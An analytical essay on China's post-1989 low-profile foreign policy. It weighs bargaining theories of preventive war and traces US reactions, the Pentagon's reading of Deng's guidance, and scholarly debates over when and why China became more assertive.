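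Powell's argument applies only if the established power can lock in its advantage by acting now. The United States probably could not have done this to China in the 1990s. Goldstein says that by then China's nuclear arsenal, though small and partly vulnerable, was enough to make an attacker fear terrible retaliation. In Powell's model, this means the fraction that war would destroy was very large, so preventive war did not make sense at almost any rate of Chinese growth.

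China's leaders worried more about sanctions and closed markets, which would have slowed China's growth only while they lasted. Other countries would have been tempted to take the lost business, as Japan's early return to lending after 1989 suggests. The low profile therefore had to ward off a milder threat than the one in the model, which makes it harder to say how much the low profile mattered.

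Powell mentions a different route to war that may better explain China's case. Maintaining enough forces to deter a rival costs money every year, and a state may eventually prefer to fight if war would cost less than deterring the rival for ever. A rising power that keeps its own forces small lets other states spend less on deterring it, which makes peace less expensive for them. China's choice to put defence last among the four modernisations, which Mastro reads as a way of avoiding provocation, would have had this effect whatever the motive.

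The models of Fearon and Powell also assume that the two sides want opposite things and know it. American policymakers in the 1990s were unsure whether China's aims conflicted with theirs. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a later article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, analyses this kind of uncertainty and lets the established power choose limited containment, a middle course between accepting the rise and attacking. Containment reduces what a hostile rising power gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The established power can then avoid a preventive war even when the shift in power is large. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the established power knows that the rising power's aims conflict with its own.

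In the 1990s the United States traded with China while strengthening its alliance with Japan, so a mixed response describes its policy better than a simple choice between accommodation and attack. A rising power that keeps a low profile might therefore avoid war but still face some containment.

Deferral also assumes that the thing in dispute will still be there later. Goldstein reports that by 1994 other claimants, mainly Vietnam and the Philippines, had spent several years occupying features in the Spratly Islands, and that Beijing thought waiting was weakening its position. In the example, the second prize is worth 1 whatever happens in the first period. If rivals can take part of that prize during the first period, waiting is worth less, and even a government that believes in waiting may decide to stop.

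Finally, Fearon treats each state as a single rational actor. He admits that domestic politics can matter a great deal but leaves it out to see what follows without it. Yamazaki's diplomats and generals were not a single actor. Deferral requires someone to hold back the people who want their share now. Deng could do this, but he was in his late eighties.

Despite these gaps, the idea of deferral explains evidence that is hard to reconcile with the other readings. Deng described the low profile as a stage on the way to greater influence, which doesn't fit well with the claim of some diplomats that it is permanent. He also spoke too openly about China's prospects to fit easily with the view that he was hiding them. Deferral also explains why Party leaders tied their restraint to the balance of power, as Doshi's documents show, without assuming that they had already decided to take America's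 place.

It is less reassuring about what happens next. In the example, a slowly rising state whose only hostile aim is a larger share still goes from a tenth of the prize to seven tenths as soon as it can.

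## Did the low profile buy China time?

A state that postpones its quarrels gains time only if the states that could hold it back also wait. The United States did wait. It eased its 1989 sanctions within a few years, gave China permanent low tariffs in 2000, and announced a strategic turn towards Asia only in 2011, when China already had the world's second-largest economy. Whether Chinese restraint caused the United States to wait is less clear, because Americans had several reasons to do so that had little to do with China's behaviour.

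### What each reading predicts

If Yamazaki is right that the phrase was mainly for domestic use, foreign governments should have reacted to what Chinese ships and diplomats did much more than to the phrase itself. If the diplomats are right that it meant lasting modesty, China should have held back even in disputes it cared about, and foreign alarm should have faded as people came to understand the phrase. If the low profile was cover for a plan, Washington was patient partly because it misjudged what China wanted, and it should have become much less patient once it suspected the truth. If China was deferring its claims, reactions should have depended on how strong it was and how hard it pressed those claims, whatever others thought of its motives.

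Much of what happened between 1989 and 2008 fits all of these explanations. The episodes that help distinguish between them are those in which China pressed a claim while still weak or Washington was patient although China had conceded nothing.

### The trade decision of 1994

China's largest gain of the early 1990s came from a dispute in which it refused to give way. In May 1993 Bill Clinton, who had accused Bush of coddling tyrants in Beijing, signed an order that tied the next renewal of China's most-favoured-nation status to human rights. China had to let people emigrate, honour an agreement not to export goods made by prisoners, and show overall progress on other matters, including the release of political prisoners and the treatment of Tibet.

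In March 1994 Chinese police detained several dissidents shortly before the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, arrived in Beijing. The premier, Li Peng, told Christopher that China would never accept the American idea of human rights. On 26 May Clinton admitted that China had not made the progress he had asked for, but he renewed China's trade status anyway and stopped tying it to human rights. He kept some of the 1989 sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition. He pointed out that exports to China supported more than 150,000 American jobs, and he wanted Beijing's help with North Korea's nuclear programme.

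Deng had always refused to trade one-party rule for an end to sanctions, so China was acting consistently with his guidance. But Clinton changed his mind because American companies lobbied hard for access to a market growing by more than 10 per cent a year, not because China behaved modestly. This fits Goldstein's point about absolute gains. The low profile may have helped indirectly, since the companies would have had a harder case to make if China had been firing missiles near Taiwan that spring, as it did two years later.

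### Mischief Reef and the Taiwan Strait

Beijing had decided by 1994 that waiting was weakening its position in the Spratly Islands. It occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claimed, and fortified it in 1995. The ASEAN foreign ministers, who rarely criticised China, responded that March with a joint statement of serious concern. The Philippine senate had voted in 1991 to send American forces home, but in 1998 Manila signed an agreement that let them visit again.

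The quarrel over Taiwan was more dangerous. Goldstein writes that Beijing saw American ties with the island deepening and distrusted its president, Lee Teng-hui, who was rejecting offers to resume talks and was favoured to win the March 1996 election. In May 1995, after the House of Representatives had voted 396 to 0 in favour, the Clinton administration broke assurances to China by giving Lee a visa to speak at Cornell, his old university. From July China held military exercises and fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and fired more just before the election. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups, and Lee won with 54 per cent of the vote.

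Beijing thought it was defending the status quo, while its neighbours and the Americans saw aggression. In Goldstein's account, the United States and its allies then began adapting alliances built against the Soviet Union to prepare for a stronger China.

The history of the alliance with Japan doesn't fit this account neatly. The Pentagon promised to keep about 100,000 troops in East Asia in February 1995, the same month that the Philippines announced it had found Chinese structures on Mischief Reef. American officials were worried at least as much about North Korea, and about Japan drifting away from the alliance, as about China. Clinton had planned to sign the joint declaration renewing the alliance on a trip to Japan in November 1995, but a budget fight kept him at home and he signed it the following April. China's missile tests in March 1996 therefore can't have caused the declaration,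 though they made it easier to defend in Japan.

China also gained something from the crisis. In June 1998 Clinton said in Shanghai that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, a position that presidents had not usually stated so plainly in public. A Chinese general could reasonably have concluded that the missiles had made Washington more careful.

China's economy had also grown by more than half since 1992, so other countries might have been reacting to its size rather than to the missiles. The following decade helps to separate the two explanations, because the economy kept growing while the alarm subsided.

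### Reassurance and its price

The policy that officials later called "peaceful rise" was more active than Deng's. Goldstein lists what China did to show that other countries could gain from its growth. It kept its currency steady during the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when a devaluation would have hurt its neighbours' exports. It later hosted talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. It also offered the ASEAN countries a free-trade agreement on generous terms and carried out parts of it before it took effect. China's leaders hoped this would give them a "period of strategic opportunity" lasting decades.

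The Pentagon's *Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2009) also reports that China settled eleven land disputes with six of its neighbours after 1998. Giving up a claim to land is a real concession, so these settlements are better evidence of restraint than speeches are. But China gave up nothing over Taiwan, the Senkaku islands or the Spratlys, where a stronger navy would help it most. It settled the disputes in which it had little to gain by waiting and put off the rest, which fits deferral better than modest ambitions.

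Goldstein concludes that "the new approach worked". This is fair for South-East Asia, where governments that had protested in 1995 were signing trade and security agreements with China by 2003. He does not say how much of this change the Asian financial crisis would have caused anyway, by making China's neighbours need its market.

Relations with Washington were much rougher, even as China negotiated to join the World Trade Organization. Premier Zhu Rongji brought large concessions to Washington in April 1999, but Clinton feared that Congress would reject a deal and sent him home without one. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington said was a mistake, and crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy. The two governments still agreed on terms that November. The House approved permanent normal trade relations with China by 237 to 197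 in May 2000, and China joined the WTO in December 2001.

In exchange, China lowered its tariffs and opened its market, which forced painful changes on its own industries. Returning to the talks so soon after the Belgrade bombing took some restraint. But the narrow vote makes it unlikely that Americans had simply stopped worrying about China.

### Before and after September 2001

George W. Bush had called China a strategic competitor while campaigning. On 1 April 2001, ten weeks into his presidency, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. Later that month Bush offered Taiwan submarines, destroyers and patrol aircraft, and said he would do whatever it took to help it defend itself.

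After the attacks of 11 September 2001, China voted for the Security Council's resolutions against terrorism, and in October Bush spoke in Shanghai about cooperation. In December 2003 he stood beside Premier Wen Jiabao and criticised Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, for seeming to want to change the status quo. *The Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 2005) described relations since the collision as cooperative and constructive, citing the North Korean talks, joint work against terrorism and China's entry into an American scheme for screening shipping containers.

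China's strength and aims can't have changed much between April and October 2001, but by October the United States had a more urgent enemy. The comparison is imperfect because Secretary of State Colin Powell had gone to Beijing in July to repair relations, but it is still the best evidence that American patience had causes outside China.

While the Americans were busy elsewhere, China could be a little bolder without much damage to its relations with Washington. *Military Power of the People's Republic of China* (Department of Defense, 2006) records that in July 2005 China and Russia secured a statement from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation asking for a date by which American forces would leave Central Asia. But European governments, which had been close to lifting their 1989 arms embargo on China, dropped the idea that year after Beijing passed a law in March threatening force if Taiwan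 seceded. American pressure also weighed heavily in their decision.

### How the Pentagon read the phrase

American officials knew the low-profile phrase well by then. Congress had required the Pentagon to report regularly on China's military power, with an assessment covering the next 20 years, out of anger that the Clinton administration would not address the subject, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *New Pentagon Report*. In the 2002 edition, the Pentagon estimated China's real military spending at $65 billion, while Beijing admitted to $20 billion. The 2003 edition (Department of Defense, 2003) described China as pursuing "comprehensive national power", a Chinese measure that combines economic, military and diplomatic strength. The Pentagon thought Chinese leaders wanted American trade and technology but regarded the United States as a long-term challenge, as Sample (2003) reported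 for the American forces' press service in *Beijing Leaders Believe US "Poses a Challenge," Pentagon Report Says*.

The 2005 edition has a box on what the Pentagon called the "24 character" strategy. It quotes six maxims, from "observe calmly" to "never claim leadership", taken from the November 1991 issue of the Hong Kong magazine *The Mirror*. The translator rendered the low-profile phrase as "hide our capacities and bide our time" and the next maxim, about guarding one's clumsiness, as "be good at maintaining a low profile". American readers therefore saw the translation that Chinese officials prefer for the first phrase used for the second.

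The Pentagon's interpretation shifted from one edition to another:

| Edition | What the Pentagon thought the guidance meant |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A short-term wish to "downplay China's ambitions", and a long-term build-up to keep future options open |
| 2007 | A short-term wish to "downplay China's capabilities and avoid confrontation", with the same build-up; Beijing now leaning towards bolder diplomacy |
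| 2009 | Avoiding foreign risks and claims to leadership so that China could develop; only "some analysts" saw deliberate concealment |

Hiding ambitions is much more sinister than hiding capabilities, and by 2009 the Pentagon no longer claimed that China was doing either. Chinese officials had complained about the Pentagon's translation for years, and their explanations may have contributed to the change. But the Pentagon kept the wording "hide our capacities and bide our time", and the change of emphasis may owe as much to new drafters as to Chinese persuasion.

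Hsin Chih Chen's *Soft Way to Consolidate Hard Power* (2011), written at a university in Taiwan, claims that the Pentagon replaced "get some things done" with "never claim leadership". This is mostly wrong. The Pentagon found "never claim leadership" in the magazine's 1991 version, and in 2005 and 2007 it explained that "make some contributions", its translation of the same maxim, *yousuo zuowei*, was a later addition. The Office of the Secretary of Defense did leave out *yousuo zuowei* in 2009, so the complaint has some basis. But the omission is unlikely to have made China look more dangerous, since a country that promises never to lead sounds more harmless than one that means to get things done. The worrying words are "hide" and "bide", and Chen translates that phrase the same way the Pentagon does.

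By 2005 at the latest, any member of Congress could read that China might be playing down its ambitions, yet American policy hardly changed. The Department of Defense quoted Bush's 2006 security strategy, under which the United States would encourage China to choose well "while we hedge against other possibilities". After Beijing announced a 17.8 per cent rise in its military budget, Tkacik (2007), an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, advised readers of *China's Quest for a Superpower Military* to watch what China did, not what it said. People who shared his view had the evidence they wanted, but the government did not adopt the policy they favoured.

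This counts against the simplest version of the view that the low profile worked by deceiving Washington. Its defenders can answer that it kept officials uncertain, which may have been enough. In 2005 the Office of the Secretary of Defense described several possible futures for China, from assertiveness to economic collapse, and declined to call any of them more likely than the others. But uncertainty had a drawback for China too. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (2007) warned in *Military Power of the People's Republic of China* that Chinese secrecy would lead other countries to "hedge against the unknown". Debs and Monteiro's argument about hidden build-ups would lead us to expect such hedging.

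### Why Washington waited

Edelstein, who had questioned Doshi about his emphasis on American power, offers another explanation in *Over the Horizon* (2017). An established power can gain now from cooperating with a rising one, while the danger is distant and may never arrive, since the rising state could stumble or turn out friendly. Leaders with short time horizons therefore take the gains and postpone the hard choice. A rising state with a longer horizon is willing to cooperate because it grows in the meantime. His cases include Britain's dealings with the United States in the late nineteenth century and the European powers' dealings with Bismarck's Germany.

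Fearon's condition for preventive war gives a similar result. If the rising power's chance of winning would go from 0.3 now to 0.8 in the next period, an established power that gives the next period less than 0.375 times the weight of the present never attacks, even if war would do it almost no harm.

Short horizons can account for much of the other evidence, since profits from trade arrive quickly and terrorism was an immediate danger. They would also explain why officials who had to publish a 20-year assessment did so little about it. But the explanation would be circular if a government's horizon were inferred from its patience, so the horizon has to be judged some other way. The September 2001 attacks help because they increased near-term dangers for reasons unrelated to China.

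The hope that trade would change China's politics was a different kind of reason because it concerned the long run. Clinton argued in March 2000 that China was importing economic freedom by joining the World Trade Organization, and that political freedom would be hard to keep out. This hope did not depend much on evidence. China had given long prison sentences to the founders of an opposition party in December 1998 and had banned the spiritual movement Falun Gong in 1999, and Congress approved the trade bill anyway. Some members surely believed the argument, but it also gave members a respectable reason to vote the way their local employers wanted.

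Trade seems to me too narrow an explanation for the whole period, and so does terrorism.

Exporters wanted good relations in 1996 as much as in 1994, but Clinton still sent the carriers. The decisions of 1994 and 2000 came when the United States had no pressing enemy. Short time horizons explain more of the period, and they are consistent with the low profile having mattered, because a rising state that starts a crisis turns a distant danger into an immediate one.

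### High-profile and low-profile years

| Years | China's conduct | What followed | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to early 1994 | Mostly low: abstentions at the United Nations, new ties with neighbours | Sanctions eased; trade status no longer depended on human rights | A fast-growing market |
| 1994 to 1996 | High: Mischief Reef, missiles near Taiwan | ASEAN protest, American carriers, a firmer alliance with Japan | A nuclear crisis in North Korea |
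| 1997 to 2000 | Lower: steady currency, trade concessions | Presidential visits; permanent trade status | The Asian financial crisis |
| April 2001 | High: detention of the EP-3 crew | Arms offer to Taiwan | A new president with a harder line |
| Late 2001 to 2008 | Mostly low, apart from the forces facing Taiwan | Cooperation, with some hedging | Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq |
| 2010 | High: quarrels with Japan, support for North Korea | Japan and South Korea moved closer to Washington | The financial crisis of 2008 |

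Resistance rose each time China raised its profile, and it usually fell afterwards. The pattern is regular enough to take seriously, but something else also changed in each of the six periods, and six are too few to separate the causes. China also lowered its profile partly because it had just met resistance, so some of the improvement may have come from tempers cooling on their own.

The forces facing Taiwan are an awkward exception. The Pentagon estimated that China had 650 to 730 short-range missiles opposite the island in the 2005 edition of its annual report, and 1,050 to 1,150 in the 2009 edition. This build-up did not end American cooperation. Other countries seem to have reacted more strongly to sudden acts than to a steady build-up they could see.

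The last row suggests that lying low worked less well as China grew. Chen describes how Beijing reopened military contacts with Washington in January 2011 and sent Hu Jintao on a state visit, which he thought had greatly reduced the tension. The Obama administration still announced its turn towards Asia that November. This is what we would expect if a low profile only defers a reaction, since keeping quiet doesn't make a country less powerful.

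The time was valuable to China whether or not the low profile bought it. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated China's output at $1.95 trillion in 2000 and projected $4.19 trillion for 2008, both in 2008 dollars, or growth of about 10 per cent a year. The official military budget rose from $27.9 billion to $60.1 billion over the same years. At that rate of growth, an economy becomes about a fifth larger in just two years. The low profile could have produced that gain only if an earlier American reaction would have slowed China's growth. Tariffs and investment controls might have done so. A reaction like the one of 2011, which concentrated on alliances and ships and left most trade with China alone, would have made much less difference.

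## When and why China gave up the low profile

When the Obama administration announced its turn towards Asia in November 2011, many Americans already assumed that China had stopped keeping a low profile. Chinese officials insisted that it had not. Scholars have since proposed end dates for the guidance that are more than twenty years apart, mostly because some go by what leaders told their officials and others by what Chinese ships and diplomats did.

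### The proposed dates

Goldstein gives the earliest date for the end of hiding and biding, 1996. By then, Jiang Zemin had learned from the disputes over Mischief Reef and Taiwan that China, though not very rich or strong, was rich and strong enough to alarm others. He responded by making China more visible and more helpful. The date therefore marks a change in diplomatic method and has little to do with the phrase itself, which officials repeated more than ever that year. Anyone who thinks the guidance was mainly about avoiding confrontation could argue that it lasted another decade, because reassuring other countries served the same purpose.

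People who follow the official formula usually date the change to July 2009, when Hu Jintao spoke to China's ambassadors. Hu put "keep to" in front of the low profile and "actively" in front of "get some things done". Doshi treats "actively" as a sign that China had moved from blunting to building, and now wanted forces that could intervene in the region, economic leverage over its neighbours, and institutions that would let it set rules. Ambassadors would have noticed the new wording. But "keep to" suggests continuity, and defenders of the guidance such as Yang Wenchang quoted the same speech. Two of the largest building projects, the Belt and Road lending programme and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, date from 2013, after Xi Jinping had replaced Hu.

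In October 2013 Xi Jinping told a conference on relations with neighbouring countries that China's diplomats should strive for achievement, be more active and take greater initiative. Camilla Sørensen (2015), in *The Significance of Xi Jinping's "Chinese Dream" for Chinese Foreign Policy*, calls this the highest-level conference on foreign policy since 1949. That seems too strong, because the whole Politburo Standing Committee had also attended the August 2006 conference at which Hu used the low-profile phrase. Her more useful evidence comes from the analysts Bonnie Glaser and Deep Pal, whose Chinese contacts told them that internal meetings and party documents no longer mentioned the low-profile directive. If the contacts were right, somebody decided to drop it. Sørensen could not tell whether the leadership had approved a new overall guideline to replace it.

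Angela Poh and Li Mingjiang describe Xi's whole first term as transitional. They argue that China wanted to write new international rules, but that problems at home, inexperience with international responsibilities, and a clash between its economic and security aims in its neighbourhood kept it from completely abandoning the low profile.

The latest proposed date, 2017, has the most explicit textual support. That February, Xi told a forum on national security work that the international balance of forces was changing profoundly. An official commentator, writing for party cadres, explained that Western governments were less willing and less able to intervene abroad, and that it was time to leave behind the era of hiding capabilities and biding time. The wording is not Xi's, and the commentator may have been describing an era that had ended years earlier. Doshi takes this view, dating the end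 of the low-profile strategy to the financial crisis. He regards 2017 as the start of a third, global stage, which followed the British vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's election.

### Johnston's seven cases

American newspapers and blogs began to write of a newly assertive China in 2010, and the expression spread fast. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, complained that hardly anyone who used it had defined it. He proposed that a government's diplomacy is assertive when it explicitly threatens to impose costs on another state that are clearly higher than before. He then examined the seven episodes that commentators mentioned most:

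| Episode | What Johnston found |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen climate conference, December 2009 | China refused binding ceilings and strict checks, as it had since the early 1990s |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, January 2010 | The usual protests, plus a new threat to punish the companies, which he found no sign that China had carried out |
| The Dalai Lama's meeting with Obama, February 2010 | Slightly milder language than in 2007 |
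| Report that China called the South China Sea a core interest, March 2010 | Probably false |
| Plan to send an American carrier to the Yellow Sea, July 2010 | A general took a hard line and the Foreign Ministry followed him |
| Japan's arrest of a Chinese trawler captain, September 2010 | Escalation in controlled steps, perhaps no harsher than China would have managed earlier |
| North Korea's shelling of a South Korean island, November 2010 | The standard appeal for restraint on all sides |

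The core-interest story matters to the argument about modesty because Kawashima relies on it to charge that Beijing adopted the term for the South China Sea and then dropped it. Johnston traces the story to one unnamed American official quoted in *The New York Times* that April. Senior Americans who were at the meeting deny hearing any such thing, although Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said that Dai Bingguo told her so on another occasion. At least 36 per cent of later American press coverage derived from that article. The Chinese government did not counter the story until August, and then did so through academics, the media and closed meetings with governments in the region, because a public denial would have made the Foreign Ministry look soft on territory.

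Johnston also checked the claim that China punished Japan over the trawler by cutting off rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Japanese customs sort these imports into six categories, and four ports handle nearly all of them, which gives 24 figures a month. A central order should have pushed all of them down, but 46 per cent rose between August and September. The reported embargo began on 21 September, so October is the fairer test, and even then 17 per cent rose. The figures are poor evidence of an order from the top, though the other 83 per cent did not rise, so I would not rule out some interference, perhaps by customs officials acting on their own.

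Johnston's longer-term comparisons make 2010 look fairly ordinary. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, printed 447 reports on the bombing, 165 of which described American or NATO behaviour as "barbaric". Johnston also plotted how many articles in the paper mentioned sovereignty each month from 1990 to 2011. The count rose in 2009 and 2010 but stayed below its levels after the Taiwan crisis, the embassy bombing, the EP-3 collision of 2001 and the anti-Japanese protests of 2005. In 2010 China also voted with the United States 98 per cent of the time in the Security Council and supported tougher sanctions on Iran.

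These comparisons set a high bar because the earlier peaks all followed crises. A country can give up a low profile by raising its everyday level of activity without exceeding those peaks. Dingding Chen and Xiaoyu Pu objected in *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014) that Johnston's definition is too narrow because it requires an explicit threat, so a government that quietly builds on a disputed reef would not count as assertive. Johnston makes an exception for maritime disputes, accepting that China's words and conduct in the South China Sea hardened fairly sharply in 2009 and 2010, and that its response to Japan's purchase of some of the Senkaku islands in 2012 met his definition.

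### Chubb's count at sea

Andrew Chubb, in *Measuring state behavior in maritime and territorial disputes*, measured the conduct that Johnston's definition leaves out. Chubb, a scholar based in Britain, counts any statement or act that strengthens China's position in the South China Sea, whether or not it threatens anyone. He sorts these acts by how dangerous they are:

- declarative acts, such as laws, diplomatic notes and official statements
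- demonstrative acts, such as patrols, surveys and construction, which show control without confronting a rival
- coercive acts, which threaten or punish, for example by warning shots or by interfering with another country's survey
- the use of force, meaning an attack or an outright seizure.

Chubb records a case whenever China did something new, or did something more often or over a wider area than in the previous year. He found 132 cases between 1970 and 2015. He relied on government yearbooks, advisory reports and chronologies that Chinese agencies compiled for officials, because news reports would have given a misleading total. The world's press barely noticed when China took six reefs in a battle with Vietnam in 1988, but it now covers the South China Sea daily. The Chinese sources nearly always portray China as the victim, so he thinks any Chinese advance they record probably happened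 and was deliberate.

China strengthened its position in every year but four, the last of which was 1990. Chubb finds four surges, in 1973 to 1975, 1987 to 1989, 1992 to 1995, and from 2007 onwards. He counts between 3.0 and 5.1 new or intensified acts a year during the surges and about 1.8 a year at other times. The surge that began in 2007 is the longest, and it relied more on coercion. China began or stepped up coercive acts 13 times in the 37 years before 2007 and 19 times in the nine years from 2007 to 2015. The yearly rate therefore rose about sixfold, though Chubb puts it at sevenfold because he rounds the earlier rate down. Without the coercive cases, the yearly rate of new or intensified acts no longer differs by a statistically significant amount between the two periods.

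These figures don't support any of the four dates. China began to use regular coercion in 2007, before Lehman Brothers failed and two years before Hu added "actively" to the guidance. The busiest year was 2012, with nine cases, including the seizure of Scarborough Shoal, which the Philippines also claims. Xi became party leader that November, but his first three full years averaged 5.3 cases a year, barely above the average of 5.1 for the whole period since 2007. The count can understate coercion under Xi, though, because it doesn't weigh cases by size. The artificial islands with runways that China built in the Spratlys from late 2013 may count no more than an extended patrol.

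The count also suggests that the low-profile guidance never governed the South China Sea. The third surge covers almost exactly the years that Goldstein assigns to hiding and biding, and China also advanced its position in every later year of reassurance. Chubb traces the change of 2007, when regular patrols began, to decisions made nearly ten years earlier to create the laws, agencies and patrol fleets China needed to administer the waters around it. In 2012 two patrol vessels happened to be close enough to Scarborough Shoal to stop the Philippine navy from arresting Chinese fishermen, and China ended up in control of the shoal.

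China was thus preparing to press its maritime claims while its diplomats were at their most reassuring. This fits a strategy of deferral and is hard to reconcile with lasting modesty. It is weaker evidence that the low profile hid a plan against the United States, because Chubb traces the aim of pressing these claims to the 1970s and the law of the sea negotiations, when Beijing and Washington were becoming partners. According to Radio Free Asia's *Report tracks China's assertiveness at sea over the decades*, he concluded in a later study that Chinese assertiveness at sea has less to do with rivalry with the United States than people commonly assume.

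### Whether a declining America explains it

Doshi argues that Chinese leaders changed course when they judged that the United States was losing strength. This fits the 2017 commentary very well, since the commentator gave that reason himself. But it does not explain China's conduct at sea well, because leaders made that judgement too late for it to have caused decisions in the late 1990s.

The evidence for 2009 conflicts. Johnston reports that from the middle of that year, the Central Party School and the think tank that held the November 2010 roundtable ran several internal conferences on American decline, and that the moderates were not obviously losing. Cui Liru, who headed the think tank and advised the leadership, told students in March 2010 that China still needed stable relations with the United States above all. Johnston found no sign that Hu, Xi or Dai Bingguo believed that power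 had shifted enough to give China new openings. But he was writing in 2013, three years before outsiders could read the 2009 speech in Hu's *Selected Works*.

The history of the phrase "great changes unseen in a century," which party writers now use for Western decline, gives some support to Johnston. Doshi finds one of its first uses in a 2009 essay on the financial crisis by Yuan Peng, an America specialist at the same think tank. It then largely disappeared, because Chinese commentators still expected the United States to remain the only superpower. Yang Jiechi, the state councillor for foreign affairs, revived it a week before Trump's inauguration in January 2017, and Xi used it at the end of that year. If leaders needed eight years to adopt the phrase, they were probably less sure of Western decline in 2009 than Doshi's theory requires.

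### Pressure at home

Other writers think that Chinese leaders had to act tough to satisfy nationalists, rivals or the army. Johnston tested the claim about nationalists with a survey of Beijing residents. Between 2007 and 2009 the share he classes as strongly anti-Japanese rose from 41 to 52 per cent, while the share he classes as anti-American stayed at 34. The share who thought China better than most other countries rose from 74 to 93 per cent. But he points out that nobody has explained how these opinions would affect policy when leaders face no elections. Hu was preparing to hand over power, which might as easily have made him cautious as tough. He had sat since 1999 on the commission that commands the army, and Johnston found no sign that his control over the army slipped in 2010.

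In his own cases, however, diplomats did come under pressure. On 1 July 2010 Ma Xiaotian, a deputy chief of the general staff, declared that China resolutely opposed American exercises in the Yellow Sea. Five days later the Foreign Ministry's spokesman merely advised everyone to stay calm, but two days after that he was using Ma's words. The ministry refused to deny the core-interest story in public for much the same reason. In both cases, once a harder position was public, fear of looking weak kept diplomats from taking a softer one, but it did not produce the harder position. Goldstein finds a similar fear on a larger scale. After 2008, as in the mid-1990s, party leaders thought that other countries were challenging China's core interests and that the party would lose its standing as the nation's defender if it failed to respond.

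I think domestic pressure better explains why China could not back down than why it became more assertive. This fits Yamazaki's account of diplomats on the defensive in the 1990s.

### An elephant behind a sapling

In August 2018 a writer in the *People's Daily* gave a simpler reason, explaining that China was now so large it could no more avoid attention than an elephant could hide behind a sapling. Goldstein thinks Xi also concluded that other countries would watch China closely whatever it did, so Deng's approach was no longer available.

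In *China Must Not Overplay its Strategic Hand* (2017), the Tsinghua scholar Yan Xuetong puts the turning point at China's rise to second-largest economy in 2010. He says that the low profile worked while China lacked overall strength, but worked less well afterwards because foreigners expected more of a country that size and accused it of shirking its responsibilities.

China's size explains why a low profile stopped earning it much goodwill, but not the conduct that alarmed its neighbours. A country too big to hide can still act with restraint, and Beijing's writers have an obvious interest in suggesting that China had no choice. Chubb points out in E-International Relations' *Continuity and Change* that China made many of its boldest moves in the South China Sea when it was much weaker, including its use of force against Vietnam in 1974 and 1988. Growth does help to explain why the surge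 that began in 2007 has lasted so long, since a poor country could seize a reef but could not pay for a large fleet of patrol ships year after year.

### Whether the active line worked better

Yan (2014), in *From Keeping a Low Profile to Striving for Achievement*, defends the change by pointing to its results. Several scholars had predicted that an assertive policy would fail. Yan looked at China's foreign relations over the previous two years and concluded that they had improved overall and that striving for achievement was the more efficient strategy.

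Under the low profile, China had put economic relations first and avoided taking sides. According to Sørensen, Yan wanted China to put political aims ahead of economic ones and to treat friends and opponents differently. It would give money and even military protection to neighbours who supported its rise, and ignore or punish those who resisted it. It would also gradually move away from its refusal to form alliances. Yan expected this to give smaller countries a reason to align with China and to believe its promises. He conceded that others could easily mistake the approach for aggression, and that it might lead to a military clash, above all with Japan.

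The American "pivot" to Asia in 2011 is the usual evidence against him. Clinton made the case for it that autumn in her essay "America's Pacific Century". In November Obama told the Australian parliament that the United States was in the Pacific to stay, and announced that American marines would train in northern Australia. The following June, his defence secretary said that 60 per cent of the navy's ships would be in the Pacific by 2020. Goldstein argues that China's conduct after 2008 helped bring about the pivot. Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Vietnam all became warier of China and sought closer ties with Washington, which welcomed them.

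The timing gives Yan a partial answer. The pivot came before the two years he studied, so it was a response to Hu's last years, which Goldstein calls a time of strategic incoherence. China was then still promising a peaceful rise while quarrelling with its neighbours, and it offered them little for siding with it. The Americans also pivoted because they were leaving Iraq and wanted to redirect their forces. The pivot therefore shows that pressing claims hurt China, but it does not test Yan's policy of rewarding friends.

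Later events fit his argument less well. His article appeared on 22 April 2014. Six days later the Philippines, which had taken China to international arbitration over the South China Sea the year before, signed an agreement that let American forces use its bases. In May a Chinese state company moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, and Vietnamese crowds attacked factories that they took to be Chinese. Under Xi, relations improved with many countries, particularly those that wanted loans. But they got worse with several neighbours on the disputed seas, where a hostile coalition would do China most harm, though two years was a short time to judge by.

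By August 2017 Yan was worried that China was moving too fast, though he still thought the change of 2012 to 2014 had been right. He wrote in the *Global Times*, a party tabloid, that China was not a superpower and that a foreign policy fit for one would overstretch it. He argued that it should spend its limited resources in East Asia, not in Africa, Europe or Latin America, and that a rising power should pause after making some gains to consolidate them. He ended by recalling the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise in a few years, which caused a catastrophic famine. Yan had given up the low profile, but he still thought a state should time its moves and match its demands to its strength.

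### The attempted return of 2018

The following year Beijing tried to draw less attention to "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan it had published in 2015. The plan covered ten industries, including robots, aircraft and advanced information technology, and aimed for Chinese firms to supply 70 per cent of core components and basic materials by 2025. The Trump administration treated it as proof that China meant to take over the industries of the future, and cited it in the March 2018 report that justified new tariffs. By that summer officials had told state media to stop using the name. Premier Li Keqiang had mentioned the plan in earlier annual reports to the legislature, but left it out in March 2019.

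The plan's name was part of a wider argument in China about boasting. Critics blamed triumphant propaganda for provoking the Americans, and in September 2018 Deng Xiaoping's elder son, Deng Pufang, said in a speech that China should keep a sober mind and know its place. The elephant article appeared during this argument and in effect replied to the critics that modest language would not have helped.

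The author was right about the tariffs. Washington extended them that September and raised them again in May 2019, when it also restricted sales of American technology to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Dropping the plan's name made the plan harder to quote, but anyone could still read the original text, and Beijing kept supporting the same industries.

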